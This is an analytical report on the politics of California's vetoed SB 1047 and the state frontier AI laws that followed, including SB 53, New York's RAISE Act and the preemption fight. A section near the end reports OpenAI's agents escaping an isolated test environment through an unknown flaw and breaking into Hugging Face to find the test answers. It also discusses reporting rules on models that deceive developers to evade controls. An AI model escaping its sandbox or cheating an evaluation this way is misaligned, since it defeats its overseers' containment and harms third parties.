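The companies might have opposed rules on frontier models even without SB 1047. Horowitz objected to compute thresholds before the bill existed, and OpenAI trains frontier models, so it would worry about rules on them in any case. New York legislators were also considering a bill of their own by then. These facts explain the companies' dislike of frontier rules better than their sudden interest in what states might do, because in 2023 they had argued over such rules with Washington.

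Other causes also don't easily explain who joined the opposition in 2024. Founders and open-source programmers who had never written to a legislator did so about SB 1047, and eight California Democrats in Congress lobbied their own governor against it. Colorado's act also drew a letter from startups, but nothing on this scale. But most of the founders and programmers don't reappear among the donors and organizers of 2025 and 2026, so they help explain the veto more than what came later. The same is true of the Democrats, whose senators all voted to remove the moratorium.

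The opposition's focus on a network of safety groups is a more lasting effect of the SB 1047 fight. Without a bill sponsored by the Center for AI Safety, Leading the Future's founders might still have complained of an organized effort to slow AI down, but they would have had fewer names to cite.

Imagining only that SB 1047 was never introduced may also be the wrong way to test its effect. Its sponsors had money, a draft and a theory of catastrophic risk, and Congress was not passing anything. If Wiener had declined, they would probably have found another author, in California the following year or in New York. The first state fight over frontier models would then have come in 2025, after Trump's election, and the bill's supporters would have faced a president who opposed state AI laws and a venture capital firm that already had a political budget. Opponents would quite possibly have formed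 the same super PAC in response to that bill.

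## Did pursuing a state law cost safety advocates more than it gained?

Even if opponents of AI regulation would have organized without SB 1047, the bill could still have been a mistake for its supporters. They might have made unnecessary enemies or tied their cause to allies who would harm it later. Critics have made several arguments of this kind, and for each one it matters whether the harm came from how Wiener and the sponsors wrote and promoted SB 1047 or would come from any law that puts real duties on AI developers. Supporters could have avoided the first kind of harm with a different bill, but they can avoid the second only if they stop asking for such laws.

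### Did the bill try to do too much?

Dean Ball, a critic from outside the safety movement, argued the day after the veto that SB 1047 was "biting off more than it could chew". In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he listed what the bill contained: liability for large models, identity checks on data centre customers, a new auditing industry with a regulator to oversee it, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. Only liability had drawn much public debate, and Ball took the lack of debate about the customer checks as a sign of how ambitious the bill was. He recommended separate efforts on audits, transparency and whistleblowers, and bet that serious work on any one of them would produce something sensible.

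His advice makes sense only if the bill lost because of its size and critics would have accepted smaller pieces. But if, as he observed, hardly anyone argued about the customer checks, dropping them would not have won over many opponents. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their cost and ignored how people used them, not that it covered too many subjects.

The customer checks may have hurt the bill behind the scenes, though. According to *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by the film's maker, the checks worried Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, while safety-minded employees at Anthropic wanted the company to support the bill. The post describes Anthropic's cautious endorsement as an attempt to please both, but cites no documents. If it is right, a bill without the checks might have had Anthropic's support earlier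 and with fewer reservations.

Early drafting mistakes also did damage. In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, Kohler and Klaus (2024), outside analysts who favoured some mandatory safety rules, thought SB 1047 became a "lightning rod" partly because its first version included "arguably extraneous provisions such as perjury penalties" and unfamiliar legal language that might have affected open models. The documentary's maker mentions that an early version would also have covered more and more models well behind the frontier as training became more efficient, until a June amendment added the $100 million threshold. Supporters fixed these problems, but critics had already formed their opinion of the bill.

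Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, answered Ball on Astral Codex Ten with a saying he borrowed from socialists: "That already was the compromise." He wrote that supporters had weakened the bill considerably, and that the large technology companies had ignored the concessions and misrepresented what was left. He said it was up to Ball to show that some hidden group of opponents would have dropped their opposition if supporters had weakened the bill slightly more.

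Much of the record supports Alexander. Aaronson wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that Wiener had revised the bill after consulting "pretty much every faction of the AI community". In mid-August Bengio (2024) still hoped that further amendments would meet industry's main concerns, and legislators did soften the bill again before the final votes. The host who introduced The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*, a debate between Ball and a lawyer for one of the sponsors, thought the new version was less ambitious and probably better. None of this changed the main opponents' position. In *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry and separate from the safety movement, describes large parts of the industry fighting even this narrow measure "with all their might".

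Ball's position shows why concessions had limited value. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he granted that if dangerous models already existed, the amended bill would be "among the lightest touch ways" of dealing with them. But he didn't believe they did, and no redrafting could have settled that disagreement. He was still willing to consider transparency rules.

Alexander also looked at the stock market. The day before the veto, prediction markets gave the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law, so if investors expected it to hurt AI companies, the veto should have raised those companies' share prices by about a third of the expected damage. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by 0.5 percent on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. This is decent evidence that investors didn't expect a disaster, but it doesn't rule out moderate harm. If the bill would have cut these companies'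 value by 3 percent, the veto should have added only about 1 percent, which is easy to miss in a day's trading. The test also provides little evidence about startups or open models, which were the critics' main concern.

Later events partly support both men. As Ball had predicted, SB 53, the slimmer bill that Newsom signed in 2025, met less resistance. Leicht wrote in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that accelerationists "ultimately shrugged and accepted" it. But Leading the Future then targeted Alex Bores over New York's RAISE Act, which Leicht says people generally saw as reasonable and moderate, and the White House called a Utah bill built mostly on safety plans and incident reports "unfixable". A smaller bill could get a governor's signature without satisfying the organized opposition.

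Opposition to the perjury penalty, the loose early definitions and perhaps the customer checks was therefore specific to SB 1047. Any bill that made developers liable for catastrophes would have provoked a fight over liability.

### Was it too timid instead?

Some safety supporters regret the bill for the opposite reason. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had advised friends who helped draft it to say much more explicitly that AI could cause human extinction and to write rules strong enough to prevent it. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Soares (2025) recounts that one of those friends instead concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have passed if the drafters had diluted it a little more.

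Soares pointed instead to Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and to JD Vance, who said it would entrench the existing technology companies. Soares thought politicians had taken the safety proposals as an attempt at regulatory capture in an ordinary industry. He thought they had reason to be suspicious, because people who really expected everyone to die would be unlikely to settle for annual reports.

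That understates the bill, which did more than ask for reports. His reading of the politicians is also incomplete. Zoe Lofgren and the other House Democrats who opposed SB 1047 knew it concerned extinction and objected partly for that reason. Talking more about extinction would have made the bill easier to dismiss as speculative. Vance's remark repeats an argument that Marc Andreessen published before the bill existed, so it is weak evidence about how Wiener's allies should have worded their arguments.

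Soares admitted that he and his friend had each read the veto as confirming what they already believed. He had better evidence from 2025, when national security professionals and other public figures praised a book on extinction risk that he had written with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The friend, who was advising him on the endorsements, said they were "slightly breaking" their model of what Washington would accept. But the friend still wasn't sure that SB 1047 should have been bolder, since plain speaking might work in 2025 even if it would not have worked in 2023. Endorsing a book is also much less politically risky than voting for a law, and Soares wrote that the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public.

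The film-maker had milder second thoughts, concluding that many of the founders at a party to celebrate the veto were sincerely worried about open-source AI and that some criticisms left out of the film seemed valid. One interviewee wanted rules on the products built with models. Another, Gabriel Weil, thought the bill was too weak and wanted developers to be liable for harm even when they had taken care. Supporters could hardly have satisfied both, but they could have told the worried founders apart from the campaigners sooner and spent more of the summer on those founders.

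### Did the fight divide people who could have cooperated?

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment who writes sympathetically but critically about safety advocates, has made the fullest case that they and accelerationists are wrong to treat each other as their main opponents. He traces today's coalitions to the debate over SB 1047, which he says united the safety movement's opponents but also brought it legislators and other allies. He argues that accelerationists and safety advocates have more in common with each other than with politicians who simply dislike technology companies, because both think AI will transform the world and both want the benefits.

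In *A Coalition For The Future*, Leicht described a 2025 conference in Berkeley where many of the guests had been on opposite sides over SB 1047. Most of the people he spoke to would have accepted a bargain on federal law, but they doubted that the other side would honour it. "People remember the sometimes-ugly past policy fights," he wrote.

The bargain was a version of one that Ball had proposed in autumn 2025. Congress would pass national safety rules for frontier models and in return preempt state laws on frontier safety and on some other subjects where a patchwork seemed likely. Ball's version relied largely on writing SB 53 into federal law. Leicht thought safety advocates would need more than that, such as light testing before release or some basic regulation of the companies themselves. The advocates would have to keep the federal rules narrow and resist adding clauses to please their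 allies. He suggested that the talks start in private. Andreessen Horowitz wouldn't have to endorse the result, but it would have to let congressional offices know that it wouldn't fight it.

Leicht argued that safety advocates should accept because delay would hurt them. Voters were starting to care about AI, but mainly about jobs and children. Unions and child safety groups had readily joined the fight against the moratorium because it threatened everyone's preferred laws, but these groups had little reason to spend their influence on frontier rules when a simpler law would meet their own concerns. A safety clause attached to a popular bill would also be the easiest part to cut. Leading the Future might be unable to stop a child safety law, but it could get one clause removed that few voters had noticed. Leicht did not advise waiting for the midterms either, because a partisan bill would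 struggle in the Senate whoever won. By late November 2025 he was writing that a "pyrrhic victory" might be better than postponing the question.

Several of his forecasts can be compared with what happened:

| Leicht's forecast, autumn 2025 | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public concern about AI would grow without making federal frontier rules easier to pass | Voters had turned against AI and data centres, but Congress had not passed a frontier law |
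| Safety donors could not match the amount or breadth of Leading the Future's money | Public First said it had spent more than its rival, but it backed 17 candidates for Congress against 48 |
| Tactics copied from the crypto industry would work badly, because voters care more about AI | Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive general elections lost |
| Both camps in the frontier debate would lose influence to populists | The leading preemption bill, the FRONTIER Act, still concerned frontier developers |

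Leicht was right about the hardest problem, turning public unease into safety law, but too pessimistic about how safety advocates would fare in the meantime. They gave up nothing, kept the state laws, and now face a Congress in which Democrats who want to protect those laws have the majority. They missed a better deal only if Congress would have passed one, and Leicht thought it quite possible that it wouldn't.

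The bargain also depended on state laws, because without them accelerationists would have had nothing to gain by agreeing to federal safety rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the core elements of state frontier AI bills in California, New York and elsewhere are now inspiring possible federal legislation. Safety advocates may have made enemies by going to the states, but they also gained something to offer in negotiations over federal rules.

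Leicht's evidence that SB 1047 itself hardened the camps consists mostly of conversations and his own impressions, and he gives other reasons for the hostility. *The Devil You Know* asks why David Sacks attacked safety advocates more than populists who were far more hostile to technology. Leicht mentions old Silicon Valley quarrels and the safety movement's own "overreaches and hasty political alignments". But he thinks people underrate a simpler reason, which is that no Republican senator belonged to the movement, so attacking it was politically safe, whereas mocking worries about jobs or mental health would have angered powerful members of Sacks's own party. That reason would have applied even without SB 1047.

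Ball's later work also suggests that the fight left cooperation possible. In August 2024 he wrote a harsh article in Pirate Wires tying Wiener's bill to effective altruist money. A few weeks later he called the safety movement a "long-term friend" of anyone who wanted technology to go well, and a year after that he proposed the federal bargain. Leicht blamed more recent events for making a deal harder, especially Leading the Future's decision to attack Bores. The first serious attempt to regulate frontier models was likely to divide people who disagreed about the danger, but accusations from both sides in 2024 probably made the division more bitter than it had to be.

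### Did allies on the left make safety a partisan cause?

After the veto, Ball also warned safety advocates about their choice of allies. Late in the campaign, Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred members of SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union. Ball wrote that some of them dismissed the idea of catastrophe and supported the bill because they disliked AI in general. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast popular with effective altruists, then asked on X whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" for a much larger bill covering unions, actors and disinformation. Ball feared an "unholy alliance" that would turn a small, pro-technology movement into "just another generic left-wing cause", though he conceded that the alliance might work.

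Alexander took the idea more seriously than Ball had hoped. He admitted that the union's first letter read as if the union would support almost any law against AI, though in a later open letter people in show business showed more interest in extinction. Fair coverage in socialist magazines had also surprised him. *Jacobin* had summed up the dispute as "capitalism versus humanity", and the editor of *Current Affairs* wrote that he had come to take AI much more seriously. Alexander thought that safety advocates, by opposing large technology companies, had answered the left's old suspicion that they worked for those companies. He proposed comparing what Ball's side and the socialists each offered and taking the better deal. He also noted that an effective altruist had written the *Jacobin* article, which makes the magazine's sympathy less striking.

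The 2024 fight over SB 1047 did not divide along party lines. This counts against the fear that Republicans saw the bill as left-wing and rejected AI safety because of it. Elon Musk supported the bill, and even The Nation (2024), a left-wing magazine, described Wiener as "far from a burn-it-down leftist". *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047* (Bailey, 2024), by an outside critic at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, called the opposition surprisingly bipartisan. From the New World counted the Republican Jay Obernolte among the opponents, alongside Pelosi and other Democrats.

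The following summer, the moratorium gave Republicans a chance to oppose state regulation, and many declined. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, attributes much of its defeat to public support for AI regulation, which Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, and Senator Marsha Blackburn used to put pressure on the party. Bannon's objections went beyond children and artists. He told Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, that "we are summoning the demon", and asked whether "the tech bros" or the American people would be in charge. Senator Josh Hawley joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal on a bill that contained safety proposals. It seems unlikely that a few hundred actors had turned Republicans against regulating AI.

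This evidence is incomplete, however, because most Republicans who opposed the moratorium were defending other kinds of state law. They could have voted the same way while thinking that frontier safety was a Democratic obsession. Leicht warned that senators who propose bills with little chance of passing may behave differently when they have to govern. The White House opposed frontier rules even in Utah, where a Republican had written them.

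But that doesn't make the actors responsible. If Sacks singled out safety advocates because they had no friends in the Republican Party, their mistake was having too few allies on the right, and dropping the ones on the left would not have protected them. California was a poor place to find Republican allies because Democrats control its legislature. So whatever partisan risk there was came mostly from starting in California, and any frontier bill there would have carried it.

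### Can safety advocates use popular anger at AI?

An alliance also needs to deliver the laws its members want, and Leicht doubts that a popular movement would do this for AI safety. In September 2025, as the campaign group PauseAI was growing and Soares and Yudkowsky were about to publish their book, he argued that a popular movement needs simple demands that don't change much, whereas AI safety policy keeps changing as researchers learn more. A demand to pause at the level of GPT-4, or to limit training to 10^25 operations, would already have been out of date. Road safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone can count deaths on the road. AI safety advocates have no such count for the risk of extinction, so their followers could easily drift to demands about jobs or data centres.

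He also feared that safety groups would spoil the support they already had. Blackburn and Bannon had persuaded senators in 2025 because the public opposition looked genuine. He thought senators might have ignored the phone calls if opponents could have traced them to a movement with wealthy funders. He preferred small organizations with a definite constituency and recommended Encode as a model, because it had paired its youth campaigning with laws against child sexual abuse material. Encode had also co-sponsored SB 1047, joining the fight that others regret.

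Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published after protesters rallied outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, argues the opposite, that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. The 2026 elections didn't settle the disagreement. The anger that Leicht expected did appear, much of it about data centres and jobs, as he had predicted, and candidates who promised to regulate AI benefited. But safety groups had not built a mass movement by then, so nobody has tested whether they could have steered that anger towards frontier rules.

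Either way, this is a problem for any frontier safety law that depends on voters. The legislature passed SB 1047 with little popular mobilization, and the bill's supporters turned to actors and unions mainly at the end.

### Did the bill wake up rich opponents?

The clearest arguments that SB 1047 hurt safety advocates more than it helped them have come from their opponents. Brian Chau, in From the New World's *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, said that the movement had gained ground by "exploiting a political vacuum". On that view, the movement did best when few people were watching, and SB 1047 ended that advantage.

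Before the bill passed, the technology investment firm Air Street argued in Air Street Press' *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster* that safety groups had built research organizations with neutral names that produced policy proposals and clear explanations, while their opponents posted memes on X. "One side has just not shown up to the fight," the firm wrote. It told opponents to stop accusing safety advocates of bad motives, answer their best arguments, collect evidence from startups, and offer alternative policies. Bailey gave similar advice after the veto, telling the industry to replace reactive lobbying with "proactive outreach and education".

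Some opponents did learn to organize from the SB 1047 fight. Lobbying on both sides grew so intense that Newsom said the bill "had created its own weather system", according to *California's AI Act Vetoed*, an article in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*. It is less clear whether supporters could have avoided this and still passed a meaningful law.

Safety advocates had in effect already tried a quiet approach. Wiener was talking to people about AI safety by March 2023, more than a year before most opponents noticed the bill, and it drew wide attention only when it looked likely to pass. A legislature has to publish its bills and vote on them, so the companies a bill would regulate will eventually hear of it. A bill limited to whistleblower protection might have avoided that attention, because the companies had few objections to that part. But it would have left developers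 free to release a dangerous model, which the sponsors most wanted to prevent.

The richest opponents were also politically active before the bill. Ben Horowitz, for example, pledged campaign money in 2023. In Europe, the French developer Mistral had already fought the EU's AI Act, hiring a former French digital minister as an adviser, and Air Street credited its lobbying with softening the rules for open models. Bailey urged the industry to organize because legislators in 45 states had introduced 694 AI bills that year. These firms would very likely have acted if any state had come close to making them liable for catastrophes.

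SB 1047 did alert some founders and academics, and their opposition hurt safety advocates in the summer of 2024. The harm was probably temporary, because few of them joined the later campaigns.

Alexander thought the controversy had helped safety advocates. He wrote that they had made the political class listen and had forced their opponents to say on the record that AI needed no such rules. He expected a victory the next year or soon after, and Newsom did sign a weaker bill in 2025. The AI companies were also much richer by 2026 than they had been in 2024. If safety advocates had put off their first serious fight until then, they would have had fewer allies in legislatures and no experience of passing a bill.

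## What did state laws achieve that waiting for Congress would not have?

By December 2026 Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, but three states had. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has since passed SB 315. For people who backed SB 1047, this contrast is the main argument for pursuing state laws. It shows that waiting for Congress would have produced no law, but there is much less evidence that the state laws have changed how companies behave.

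### The argument for not waiting

Wiener told Obsolete in September 2024, the month of the veto, that the technology industry mostly did not want to be regulated. He said supporters of regulation had won some fights in California, but "in Congress, it's been even harder".

Nathan Calvin of Encode told The New Republic that some companies want to "grow and embed themselves as fast as they can", so that they are too entrenched to oversee by the time the public demands it. If he is right, supporters of regulation cannot later make up for years spent waiting for Congress. He also valued SB 53 as a precedent, the first time a US jurisdiction had said clearly that "catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI models is worth taking seriously".

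When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

Supporters of state laws were right that Congress would not act soon. The closest it came was the FRONTIER Act, which had not passed by early December 2026. The White House's main contribution that autumn was an accord with the leaders of six technology companies, which CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* described as voluntary. Wiener blamed companies for blocking federal bills, which was only partly fair.

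### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom set up an expert working group to study AI governance and recommend best practices (Jenner & Block, *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*, 2025). Its members included Fei-Fei Li, whose article had helped defeat SB 1047. The group published its report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, while the legislature was considering Wiener's second bill.

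The text of SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), credits the group with "sound principles". Its opening findings support public disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection, which became the law's main tools. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) found that SB 53 adopted key elements of the group's report. But the law left out assessment by independent outsiders, which state senator Jerry McNerney later called one of the group's main recommendations, according to La Nación's *las leyes en California que regulan el uso de la IA*.

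The bill's sponsors changed too. The California Legislature's official analysis, *SB 53*, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as sponsors. It does not list the Center for AI Safety's policy arm, which opponents had attacked over its funding in 2024.

According to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*, the Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September 2025 with 59 votes, 11 more than SB 1047 had received. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records a final Senate vote of 29–8, almost the same as the 30–9 for SB 1047. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

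### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million in computing | Models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers earning more than $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | A protocol with protections strong enough to meet a duty of reasonable care | A published framework describing the company's own approach, which it must follow |
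| Testing | Assess the model for critical harm before release, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Publish summaries of the assessments that the company's framework calls for |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No ban |
| Shutdown | Capability to shut the model down, in place before training | No duty |
| Audits | An independent audit every year from 2026 | No audit, but the company must say how far outside evaluators took part |
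| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees generally, including some contractors and unpaid advisers | Protection for employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training computation, or 30 percent for repeat violations, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

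The most important provisions lost between SB 1047 and SB 53 were the ban on releasing a dangerous model and the duty of reasonable care behind it. SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a developer had been careful enough. Under SB 53, a court mostly decides whether the company published a framework, told the truth about it and followed it, so a company can comply by setting itself a low standard and meeting it.

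The maximum fine also shrank. SB 1047's started at about $10 million for a first violation and rose with the cost of the model. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company it treats as large.

Some of the cuts answered fair criticism. Meta's strongest objection to SB 1047 was that it would have made developers responsible for versions of a model that other people had modified, and SB 53 does not do this. It also drops the Board of Frontier Models and the identity checks on data centre customers. CalCompute remains, but only as a plan that depends on future funding.

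SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 in some respects. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and their frameworks must address models that get around human oversight. SB 53 also has no minimum training cost, whereas SB 1047 would have stopped covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations once computing became cheap enough to train them for less than $100 million.

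### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's legislature passed a much stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After the technology industry lobbied against it, Governor Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of it with text modelled on SB 53.

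She signed the act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended version uses SB 53's thresholds, drops the ban and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. But New York's legislators kept several provisions that go further than California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, describe their safety measures "in detail" and pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will oversee them.

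Illinois's SB 315 also requires incident reports. Arnold and Llerena noted in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that all three states define a "critical safety incident" identically. This counts against the industry's warning about a patchwork of state laws, at least for frontier models, but it also means that all three laws share any flaw in California's definition.

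California returned to audits on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed McNerney's SB 813 and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law must register with the state and meet rules on independence from 2029. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors with state credentials. Bauer-Kahan said the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

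Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes, though an audit can reduce a company's legal liability. On 18 September Newsom went further with Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. It also raised the possibility of placing auditors inside frontier companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Two years earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required audits and the ability to shut models down.

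### Did SB 53 pass because it asked for less?

Newsom had criticized SB 1047 mainly for covering only the largest models. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold, so most of its duties apply to fewer companies. If coverage had been the decisive problem, he should have vetoed SB 53 too, but he signed it. The two bills differed most in how much they required of developers.

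Wiener told KQED, in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that he had worked with the governor on a bill that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". The law firm Steptoe described SB 53 as narrower than earlier proposals, which would have required a kill switch and third-party audits.

The fight over SB 1047 still helped because it led to the working group, whose members included one of the bill's best-known critics. The group gave Newsom the study he had asked for and legislators a report to cite. Supporters could also present SB 53 as the moderate successor to a bill that both houses had already passed. Dean Ball's advice after the veto, to split the bill into smaller pieces, would have led to something similar, but without the veto there would have been no working group report to build on.

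New York is a rough comparison, because its legislators passed a strong bill without first losing a fight like California's. Their governor cut it to about the scope of SB 53. In both states, the governor seems to have set the limit on what could become law. Starting with a stronger bill still won New York a faster reporting deadline and a dedicated office, which supporters might not have got if they had started with a copy of SB 53.

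The Senate vote barely changed, and the Assembly's 11 extra votes are weak evidence that a milder bill attracts more support, because voters had elected a new Assembly in November 2024.

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI is the clearest case of a company that opposed SB 1047 and later backed state laws. It supported the RAISE Act after Hochul scaled it back. In August 2026, a month after its models had attacked another company, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company called SB 53 an "important foundation for frontier AI safety". It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security, and to improve the controls that keep models from escaping.

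Engadget's statement that OpenAI had opposed "the bill" in 2024 must refer to SB 1047, because SB 53 did not exist then. OpenAI's conduct on SB 53 was mixed. Calvin alleged that the company had asked Newsom to gut the bill, and it also wanted the state to treat it as compliant because it had signed a voluntary European code, as The New Republic reported.

OpenAI's stated reason for the change was that states could lay the foundation for a national standard while Congress had not provided one. It also had obvious reasons to look responsible that August. Whatever its motive, the change helped safety advocates, because a company that has publicly asked for a stronger law will find it harder to call that law a burden.

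Anthropic moved from cautious support for SB 1047 to open support for the RAISE Act. Sarah Heck, its head of external affairs, wanted Congress to treat the California and New York laws as a starting point. Microsoft had not formally opposed SB 1047, but a lobbyist for Microsoft and three other large companies pushed for the 2025 moratorium, according to a Financial Times report that Obsolete cited. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, which Obsolete describes as the most aggressive opponents of state safety rules, later funded committees that worked against such rules.

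### Have the laws changed what companies do?

Published frameworks are poor evidence that SB 53 changed what companies do, because according to the law's findings, the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily, though not consistently enough. The law did make publication compulsory for companies that might otherwise have stopped or never started.

SB 53 also made it illegal to break a published promise. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said it had complied. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Without SB 53, the accusation would mainly have threatened OpenAI's reputation. But the state neither pursued the accusation in public nor rejected it, so the case does not show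 that the law constrains anyone.

SB 53 can hold companies to their plans, but it doesn't stop them from lowering their standards. A developer can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if their models approached certain danger points. The institute supported SB 1047, so it is not a neutral judge, but its finding suggests that this limit of SB 53 matters in practice.

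Outsiders cannot yet see much of what companies have filed, because incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first anonymized reports on incidents and whistleblowers are due from January 2027.

SB 53 did not drive the AI industry out of California. An August report found that the state had attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about 90 percent of the US total, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But half of that money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and SB 53 is too mild to show what SB 1047 would have done.

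### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated computing environment. AI agents built on those models used a previously unknown flaw to escape to the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

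The hack was close to what Wiener had warned about, although it did far less damage than SB 1047's definition of critical harm required. It was also the first serious test of SB 53's incident reporting, which produced no report. Jonathan Snow of the state's emergency office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

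KQED slightly overstated the limits of SB 53 when it reported that the law covers only incidents that injure or kill people or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Three of the law's four incident categories require actual harm, but the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That category excludes only tests designed to provoke such deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill, as Arnold and Llerena pointed out.

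They still thought the law arguably did not require a report. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to deceive it, and it was hard to show that a hack with limited damage had raised the risk of a catastrophe. They thought the larger problem was that the law asks a company to settle these questions before it reports, when a report is meant to help settle them. Even a required report would have needed little more than a date and a short description.

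SB 1047 would have given the state stronger grounds to require a report. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls. The definition did not require deception or exclude tests. The incident would still have had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have disputed whether it had to report. The attorney general could also have demanded OpenAI's full safety protocol and its auditor's report, rather than relying on what the company chose to publish. SB 1047 might not have prevented the hack, because its ban on dangerous models and its required assessment applied before release or other use, and exempted reasonable testing.

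State lawmakers also responded by asking for voluntary action. On 4 September, Wiener, Alex Bores and Illinois state representative Daniel Didech called on the leading companies to form an industry-wide safety pact, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported. Two of the three are among the best-known lawmakers to have written frontier safety laws, so the request suggests that they did not expect their laws to be enough.

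California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI. On 16 November he sued the company, alleging that its conduct was a public nuisance and that its business practices were unfair and fraudulent. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order changes to those practices and make the company give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

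Neither the Associated Press nor the Los Angeles Times mentions a claim under SB 53. The state's strongest action against a frontier developer so far seems to rest on general laws that would exist even if Wiener had never written an AI bill. This weakens the argument that the new laws were necessary, though it supports the broader claim that states should keep the power to act. Congress could have blocked SB 53 without preventing such a suit, because the FRONTIER Act would exempt laws of general application.

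### Did the state laws invite preemption?

Critics of the state strategy say it provoked the federal effort to override state law, but the dates only partly support this. When House Republicans proposed their moratorium in May 2025, no state had a frontier safety law in force.

SB 53 attracted federal attention after Newsom signed it. The New Republic reported that a draft of Trump's executive order called SB 53 a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law", although the order he signed named only Colorado's law. The FRONTIER Act then aimed at the duties that SB 53 and the RAISE Act share. State frontier laws gave the preemption campaign a narrower target, though they did not start it.

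Supporters of state laws reply that backers of preemption now have to offer something in return. Dario Amodei had criticized the 2025 moratorium for leaving "no national policy as a backstop". Obernolte and Trahan's 2026 bill would regulate frontier developers while limiting what states could add. The Hugging Face hack cannot explain the change, since the sponsors released their first draft on 4 June, six weeks before anyone disclosed the breach. The administration's alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model that spring may explain some of it. But by then Congress also had working state laws to copy, and companies already complying with one of them.

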